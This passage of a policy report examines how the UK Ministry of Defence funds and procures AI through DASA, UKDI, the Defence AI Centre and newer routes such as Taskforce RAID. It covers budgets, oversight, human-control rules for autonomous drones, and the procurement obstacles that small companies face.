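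The second call is about sensors that an enemy is trying to fool. Most existing software for steering sensors and combining their data assumes that nobody is using decoys or hiding. Phase 1 treated sensor management and deception separately, mostly in simulation. DASA's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) set the standard at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 out of 9, meaning a demonstration in a relevant environment. UKDI linked the call to the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect the forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons in 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. The projects can run until the end of that year, so their results will probably come too late for the web's first version.

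Innovation Support to Operations funds technology much closer to battlefield use. Its name does not mention AI, but several of its seven challenges depend on software that recognises targets or steers a vehicle without satellite navigation. UKDI's *Competition Document* (2026) required companies to offer something that could be in use within about 12 months, at a competitive price. For example, a sensor for a drone that hunts other drones should cost less than £2,000, and bidders had to estimate the cost of making 10, 100 and 1,000 a month. DASA's *Competition Document* (2025) for cycle 6 had already asked for cheap products designed for manufacture, before the name changed.

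Novel Autonomy and Robotics is for ideas at technology readiness level 1 or 2, before anyone has built a working system. UKDI's *New and novel* invited research that could be speculative or high-risk if it was based on scientific theory. If every project received the maximum funding, the money would pay for ten three-month studies and then three larger projects.

| Call | Customer | Money | Dates |
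|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold AI | Dstl's AI programme | £800,000 in total, normally up to £300,000 a project | Closed June 2023, work to finish by March 2024 |
| Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception, phase 2 | Dstl's Sensor Fusion and Management project | £1 million for up to two projects | Closed February 2026, work from May 2026 to December 2027 |
| Innovation Support to Operations, cycle 7 | An unnamed MOD customer | No total given; about £350,000 a project expected, £1 million at most | Closed May 2026, up to six months' work from September |
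| Novel Autonomy and Robotics | Dstl's Autonomy Programme | £600,000 a phase; up to £60,000 a project, then £200,000 | Closed August 2026, first projects due to start in November |

The launch documents do not list winners because they predate any awards. UKDI publishes its awards separately, after a delay of some months. It published the figures for July to September 2025 at the end of January 2026.

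### Who chose the subjects

The Intelligent Ship project is good evidence that the choice of subject depended little on DASA's head. Mason, Friend and Caldwell each headed DASA at some point during the project, but its direction hardly changed. Julia Tagg of Dstl spoke for the project as technical lead after both rounds of awards. The MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser funded phase 2 through Dstl's Autonomy Programme. Dstl also provided the £1.7 million for phase 3, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*.

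Three of the four later calls also belong to Dstl programmes. A head of DASA or UKDI can take credit for finding bidders, organising the assessment and getting contracts signed, and doing any of these badly would have damaged the projects. But the list of subjects is not a record of what Friend or Cunningham thought important.

It is harder to tell who set the problems in the operations call. UKDI shows each fundable bid to an "MOD sponsor" before allocating the money, which suggests that someone outside UKDI set them, but UKDI does not say who.

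### How much of the budget goes to AI

The £1 million for the sensor call is 0.25% of UKDI's ring-fenced £400 million a year. The two phases of Novel Autonomy and Robotics total 0.3%, but Dstl is paying for them, so the money may not come out of the £400 million. Intelligent Ship's three phases offered £5.7 million over about five years, equal to 1.4% of UKDI's budget for one year. The operations call has no published total, but its first four cycles awarded only £3.7 million combined.

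No published figure appears to give the share of UKDI's money that goes to AI. In the year to September 2025, DASA and then UKDI (2026) awarded £27.6 million through their calls, but their summary tables sort the money by competition, not technology. None of the competitions in those tables has AI in its name, though some probably funded it. In the final quarter, UKDI allocated 40% of the money after its main funding meetings, and the summary does not link that part to any competition. The investment plan's figures for AI and autonomy cover the whole MOD, so they do not show how much UKDI spends on AI either.

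The calls could therefore be a small part of UKDI's spending on AI. They are the part that outsiders can examine.

### Safety, ethics and human control

In 2019 DASA insisted on AI that could explain its conclusions to a person and give advice that someone could audit afterwards. It asked bidders to watch for problems with security, safety assurance and backup modes, but told them not to let these limit their ideas at the start. That was reasonable for six months of early research, but by the end of phase 2 the project had spent more than two years on a system meant to advise on the use of weapons, and Cooke and Tate recorded that nobody had yet considered security or safety approval in detail.

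Bidders have had to identify ethical, legal and regulatory problems throughout, and to plan points at which a project would stop if it did not get approval. Research on human participants may also need approval from the MOD's research ethics committee. In 2019, DASA warned bidders that this could take three months. It raised that figure to five months in 2020 and six in 2023.

In the two full competition documents from its time, UKDI dealt with the delay by rejecting any bid that needs the committee's approval. The ethics rules still apply, and in the operations call UKDI openly gave the committee's timetable as the reason for rejecting these bids. But this policy discourages companies from testing how people behave with their systems, and such tests produced Intelligent Ship's most interesting findings.

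The operations call sets different rules on human control for different systems. For drones that intercept other drones, UKDI required a human operator to identify and select the target, after which the interceptor would guide itself. It did not require this for one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact. These had to be able to work without outside control, finding a vehicle that had moved within a permitted area by matching it to a satellite photograph or a stored description, such as a particular model of tank, and then hitting it at a chosen angle. People would choose the target, or the type of target, and the area before launch, but nobody would have to confirm the choice before impact. The challenge on guiding uncrewed boats over their last two nautical miles, where the targets include other vessels, does not require confirmation either.

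UKDI set no limit on how often a seeker could pick the wrong target. Companies could demonstrate their software on a library of non-military objects if they showed that they could practicably retrain it on military ones. The calls are for components rather than finished systems, and the MOD could still add stricter conditions before it buys or uses such a weapon. Even so, a company designing a seeker to this specification would have little reason to include a way for an operator to call off the attack.

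### How UKDI is changing its intake

UKDI used a new two-stage application for Novel Autonomy and Robotics. Inventors first sent an overview of the idea and an outline of the technical plan, due on 11 August 2026. UKDI would then invite suitable applicants to write a full proposal by 15 September. The two-stage process is meant to spare people from writing a full bid for an idea that does not fit. It resembles the one-page proposals that DASA tried under Mason. It is not yet clear whether UKDI will use the two-stage process for every call.

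Companies bidding for the other 2026 calls could get a similar early opinion by sending an optional outline, and UKDI aims to respond within two weeks. A bid that meets the standard but is not funded now stays eligible for 12 months, and UKDI can offer it to other departments. For the first 60 days, UKDI can show them the whole proposal without asking the company again. DASA already kept some bids in reserve in 2020, but in a less organised way.

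The operations call also has a clearer ending than DASA's early competitions. After the demonstration, the MOD will move a project to further development, move it to purchase, or stop it. A sale is not guaranteed, but the MOD must make a decision at the stage where many of DASA's projects continued without one.

None of this has yet made the process quick. UKDI published the operations call on 24 February 2026 and aimed to start contracts in early September, more than six months later and nearly four months after the deadline for bids. The MOD's three-month goal applies to buying commercial technology, not to these competitions. But this was the most urgent of the four calls, and a small company would have had to wait until autumn to be paid for work the MOD wanted ready for use within a year.

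## How the funders relate to the Defence AI Centre

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) advises the MOD on artificial intelligence, sets technical standards and tests products, but it is not a fund for inventors. Companies seeking MOD money to develop an idea normally went to DASA, and would now go to UKDI. In principle the roles are complementary, since the funders find inventions and the DAIC helps the rest of defence use AI. There is little public evidence of how closely they work together. Since late 2025 the government has also added four more routes into military AI, none of which UKDI runs.

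### What the centre does

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) in November 2020. It reached initial operating capability in April 2022, and Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's technology arm, declared it operational that July in *The Defence AI Centre*. The ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) gives the centre three functions: promoting AI across defence, giving other teams shared tools and expert advice, and helping to develop AI projects and spread them quickly. The DAIC would also write technical standards and handbooks, explain AI to senior leaders, and house a head of the AI profession responsible for skills and careers.

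The MOD did not put the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) in charge of all its AI work, and wrote in the strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a head office policy team set up in 2018, would set the rules on ethics and risk, and Dstl would lead the more experimental research. The military commands and the teams that run equipment programmes would deliver most AI projects themselves. The DAIC could tell a command that a product worked, but the command would decide whether to adopt it and would have to pay for it.

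Since then, the centre has mostly done this kind of advisory work. In February 2024 it published a *Defence AI Playbook* describing six types of problem where AI might help. It has also designed a "model card", a standard form for describing an AI system. With Commercial X, an MOD team that tries out faster ways of buying, it worked on a training course called "How to buy AI". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions both the model card and the course.

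The strategy allows the DAIC to deliver projects as well as advise. These projects address problems that several parts of defence share, and some may involve contracts with companies. But the MOD does not appear to publish lists of DAIC awards like those for DASA and UKDI.

### Its heads and their influence

Air Commodore David Rowland led the DAIC when it opened. Commodore Rachel Singleton was head by September 2025, according to DSEI's *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*, and the MOD quoted Singleton as head that November. No successor appears to have been announced, so Singleton may still be in post, although the MOD's main AI announcements in the summer of 2026 do not name the centre's head.

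Rowland and Singleton both held one-star rank, two grades below Reeves. The House of Commons Defence Committee thought this was too junior. In its January 2025 report, the committee welcomed the DAIC but concluded that it had limited scope to influence how the armed forces adopted AI. techUK had told the committee that the commands had their own AI centres, and that it was unclear whether the DAIC could make them follow its approach. Some witnesses did not know where the DAIC was based, or whether it had premises at all. Phil Morris of the software company Palantir, however, said it had made "significant strides" in its first couple of years.

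Rank is a rough measure of influence. A more senior head would probably have got more meetings but would still have had to persuade the commands to spend their own money.

### Links with DASA and UKDI

On its web page, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) describes a close relationship with DASA, which helped it find inventors in the UK and abroad. The DAIC invites companies to ask DASA's regional Innovation Partners about services that the DAIC supported, but does not name the services.

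Artificial Intelligence for Defence, an Innovation Focus Area that DASA numbered IFA028, is the call most likely to have involved the DAIC. *AI on the Front Line*, a paper by the conference organiser IQPC, cites it as an example of DASA's work on new technology. This does not establish that the DAIC paid for the call, chose its subject or judged the bids. If the DAIC influenced the other AI calls, it may have done so through Dstl, which sponsored most of them and was one of the DAIC's founding partners.

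The web page is also out of date, so it is poor evidence of what the DAIC does with UKDI. It still describes DASA as a separate body and places Defence Digital in Strategic Command, which the MOD renamed in July 2025.

The people who set up the centre link it more firmly to the funders. Its core team came from Defence Digital, Dstl and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S). From April 2023 the Future Capability Group also supplied the head of the centre's headquarters and strategy team, Hugh Woodward, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. Woodward told the trade publication Defence and Security that there had been a sense that the UK needed a central hub "to lead the conversation and thinking around AI for defence".

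The Future Capability Group almost certainly became Future Capability Innovation, one of the teams that the MOD merged into UKDI. The names are nearly the same, and techUK described Future Capability Innovation as formerly part of DE&S. James Gavin, who headed the Future Capability Group in 2022, is now a deputy director of UKDI. Defence IQ's *Meet the Speakers*, a conference list from when Singleton ran the DAIC, already gave him that title. However, the MOD does not seem to have announced a change of name, and in 2026 CSIS was still proposing work for a Future Capability Group inside DE&S, probably using an old name. If the group did become part of UKDI, then UKDI has absorbed one of the DAIC's three founding partners, but it is not clear whether UKDI still supplies staff to the centre.

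### Who settles overlaps

UKDI and the DAIC now both come under Pearce, the National Armaments Director. UKDI is in Reeves's area, National Armaments Innovation, while the DAIC is in the digital area, which Dan Rodenhurst was due to take over in September 2026 as Chief Digital and Information Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* says he will lead more than 3,000 specialists and be responsible for a coherent approach to data and AI across defence. Rodenhurst and Reeves are both at director general grade.

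This arrangement divides the DAIC's founding partners between two directors general. Dstl and, almost certainly, the former Future Capability Group are in Reeves's area, while Defence Digital is in Rodenhurst's. Work that the three teams once shared through the DAIC now depends on Reeves and Rodenhurst cooperating.

No public document appears to set out who decides when UKDI and the DAIC want to do the same thing. Pearce is the first official above both, so a serious disagreement would presumably reach him. Taskforce RAID reports instead to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton. If RAID and UKDI disagreed, Knighton and Pearce would have to settle the matter or take it to the Defence Secretary.

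In March 2024, MPs asked who was in charge of military AI. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, replied that the Defence Secretary was ultimately in charge and that Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, was responsible from day to day, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The Defence Secretary is not very well placed to settle disputes, because the post can change hands quickly. John Healey held it when RAID began in June 2026, Dan Jarvis replaced him that month, and Wes Streeting had the job by 2 December.

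The Defence Committee had recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI, and that Strategic Command keep the services' AI systems compatible. The MOD roughly followed the first recommendation by putting RAID under Knighton, but it gave the compatibility task to Rodenhurst instead of Strategic Command. Knighton promised a refreshed strategic approach to AI later in 2026, which would be the obvious place to set out who does what.

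### Four newer routes

| Route | Who runs it | Money | UKDI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Arena | DAIC | Not published | None stated, though successful models may go on to UKDI |
| Taskforce RAID | A taskforce under the Chief of the Defence Staff | £100 million | Listed as a related organisation |
| Project FRONTIER AI | Rodenhurst's digital area | £100 million | None stated |
| Sovereign AI R&D procurement scheme | Sovereign AI, a government unit outside the MOD | £180 million across government | None apparent |

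The AI Model Arena is a testing service that the DAIC built with Advai, a British AI company, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests government money in security technology. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, it can compare up to 100 models at once on a military task and score them for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers get feedback, and the best models move on to the Defence Tech Scaler and "innovation pathways". The ministry did not specify whether these pathways include UKDI's calls. A model that does well still has to pass fuller tests before anyone uses it. The DAIC hoped to have the Arena live by March 2026, and later that year CSIS described it as a working pilot without permanent status.

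Taskforce RAID is meant to get AI into use rather than study it. It covers processing intelligence, mapping radio and other electromagnetic signals, automating military planning, and controlling swarms of drones. The UK government promised it exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) added that it could recruit outside the normal process and sign contracts without several layers of approval. He said the taskforce had already sped up the delivery of AI for detecting things underwater, but gave no figures.

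If RAID's £100 million covers all four years of the investment plan, that is £25 million a year, a sixteenth of UKDI's budget. The taskforce's freedom from the usual approvals may matter more than the money. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists UKDI as a related organisation but does not describe what UKDI contributes. It also lists a "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", abbreviated to DAIC. The MOD may have combined the centre with its AI policy unit, or the new name may be a mistake, since the announcement of Rodenhurst's appointment in August used the old one.

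Much less is public about Project FRONTIER AI. The MOD has described it as a lasting route for software that helps people make decisions, and has put £100 million into it, but does not appear to have explained how a company can apply.

The Sovereign AI scheme comes closest to what UKDI does. It pays small British companies to develop technology for a government customer and lets them keep the intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners on 2 December. Arondite won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the underlying system. The government presented this contract as part of the work RAID is leading, and UKDI could plausibly have funded the same project. Doubleword won £2 million to make running AI models cheaper, which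 is not specifically a military project.

### A small company's way in

A hypothetical company of 20 people makes software that combines radar, camera and radio data into one picture of what is nearby. It has tested the software on its own recordings and wants a large MOD contract.

The company would probably start with UKDI, which can pay for a demonstration in realistic conditions. The 2025 sensor competition would have suited it well but has closed, so the company would have to wait for a similar call or adapt its product to a different one.

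The company could then enter the AI Model Arena, if the DAIC was running a test on a suitable task. A good score would give it independent evidence to show buyers. The MOD has not mentioned paying participants, so the company should expect to cover its own costs.

The company then needs a military user. RAID's work on electromagnetic signals is a close match, and the company could describe its software through the taskforce's "Industry Front Door", which is only a way to send in ideas. The MOD warns that a submission is not a bid and does not commit it to buy anything, and that the taskforce may not be able to reply.

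The Sovereign AI scheme might then fund a few million pounds of further development. Arondite, which won the scheme's first defence award, is only a partly encouraging example, because the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade were already using its main product when it won.

A company that gets through all of this has a working demonstration, a good test score, an interested officer and perhaps £3 million, but it still lacks a large contract. That has to come from a command or an equipment programme with its own budget, and there is no public sign that UKDI, the DAIC or RAID can make either of them buy. The army's Asgard programme, for example, gets AI decision support through a framework worth up to £900 million. CSIS reports that the framework has 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized UK firms. A company outside it would have to wait for a chance to join or work for one of the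 26. Project FRONTIER AI could become another route to a large contract if the MOD opens it to newcomers.

Healey, Knighton, Pearce and two senior civil servants signed the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff in June. They promised a "clear pipeline" to turn successful local experiments into tools for the whole of defence, which suggests that the MOD did not already have one.

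### Doubts about how the MOD buys AI

Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, collected the reactions of founders and investors to RAID in the week after its launch. Craig Beddis of Hadean complained that start-ups wait months or years for a contract and that relying on them for "free trials and experiments" is unsustainable. Andy Bloxham, a partner at the investment firm Foresight Group, called RAID a credible attempt to move quickly, but pointed out that it is built on a buying system that was never designed for such speed. Stephen Bennington, who runs the robotics company Q5D, thought the United States was better at bringing in new companies. All three would gain from faster spending, though that alone does not invalidate their views.

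Beddis's complaint about free work applies to RAID's front door and probably to the Arena, but not to UKDI or the Sovereign AI scheme. Those two pay for development, which is a good reason to keep a separate funder. His complaint about delay applies to UKDI as well, because its operations call has a slow timetable.

Bloxham's doubt is the hardest to answer, and Knighton largely shares it. Knighton said that RAID "won't be enough on its own" and that the forces' existing uses of AI were "small scale and to some extent experimental". His remedy was to give the taskforce special freedoms and hope that its success would spread. But the small company's large contract would come from a programme without those freedoms.

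The MOD can also cite its new three-month track for software and AI. CSIS compares this with a previous average of 6.5 years to award a contract, but that average is for contracts worth more than £20 million. A small company's first sale would be much smaller, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much time the track would save the company.

CSIS is less concerned with speed than with whether the MOD knows what it is buying. An AI model can become less accurate after delivery as its surroundings change or an enemy adapts, and the MOD's standard contract terms cover patents and technical documents rather than training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. CSIS made six proposals:

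- train procurement staff in AI;
- agree a common vocabulary for describing AI systems;
- make the AI Model Arena permanent;
- write contract terms for data, model weights and changes of supplier;
- pay for monitoring and retraining throughout a system's life;
- develop a market of independent testers.

Paid monitoring and retraining would help the sensor company most, by giving it a steady income. The MOD would also be more likely to notice if the software began to confuse a fishing boat with a patrol vessel. CSIS also wants quicker approval for routine updates, so that the company could retrain its model on new recordings without repeating every test. Using the software for a new kind of operation would still require a fuller check.

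The contract terms would be harder for a company to accept. Above a certain value, the company would have to lodge its training data and model weights with a neutral third party, disclose its suppliers, and provide the tools to move the software to a competitor. The MOD has good reason to want this, because a start-up can fail while soldiers still depend on its product. But the data and weights may be most of what the company owns. CSIS recognises the danger and recommends reviewing existing intellectual property rules that put small firms at a disadvantage.

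The company is stuck between passing the test and getting its first large order. Making the Arena permanent would give it limited help, because CSIS would link the Arena's results to a later stage, the monitoring of systems already in service. None of CSIS's six proposals would require a funded programme to consider a model that had done well. They would help the MOD buy AI properly once somebody had decided to buy it. All six would also give the DAIC more work, but CSIS does not propose giving the DAIC's head a higher rank.

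The leaders' letter of June already included some similar aims. The MOD would "look to create" a way of buying that avoids dependence on one supplier and is easier for small British firms. It would also explore with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, how to evaluate any model quickly. These commitments are cautious and have no dates in the letter. The promised pipeline is the only commitment that deals directly with the point where the sensor company gets stuck, and the letter does not name an official to run it or a budget for it.
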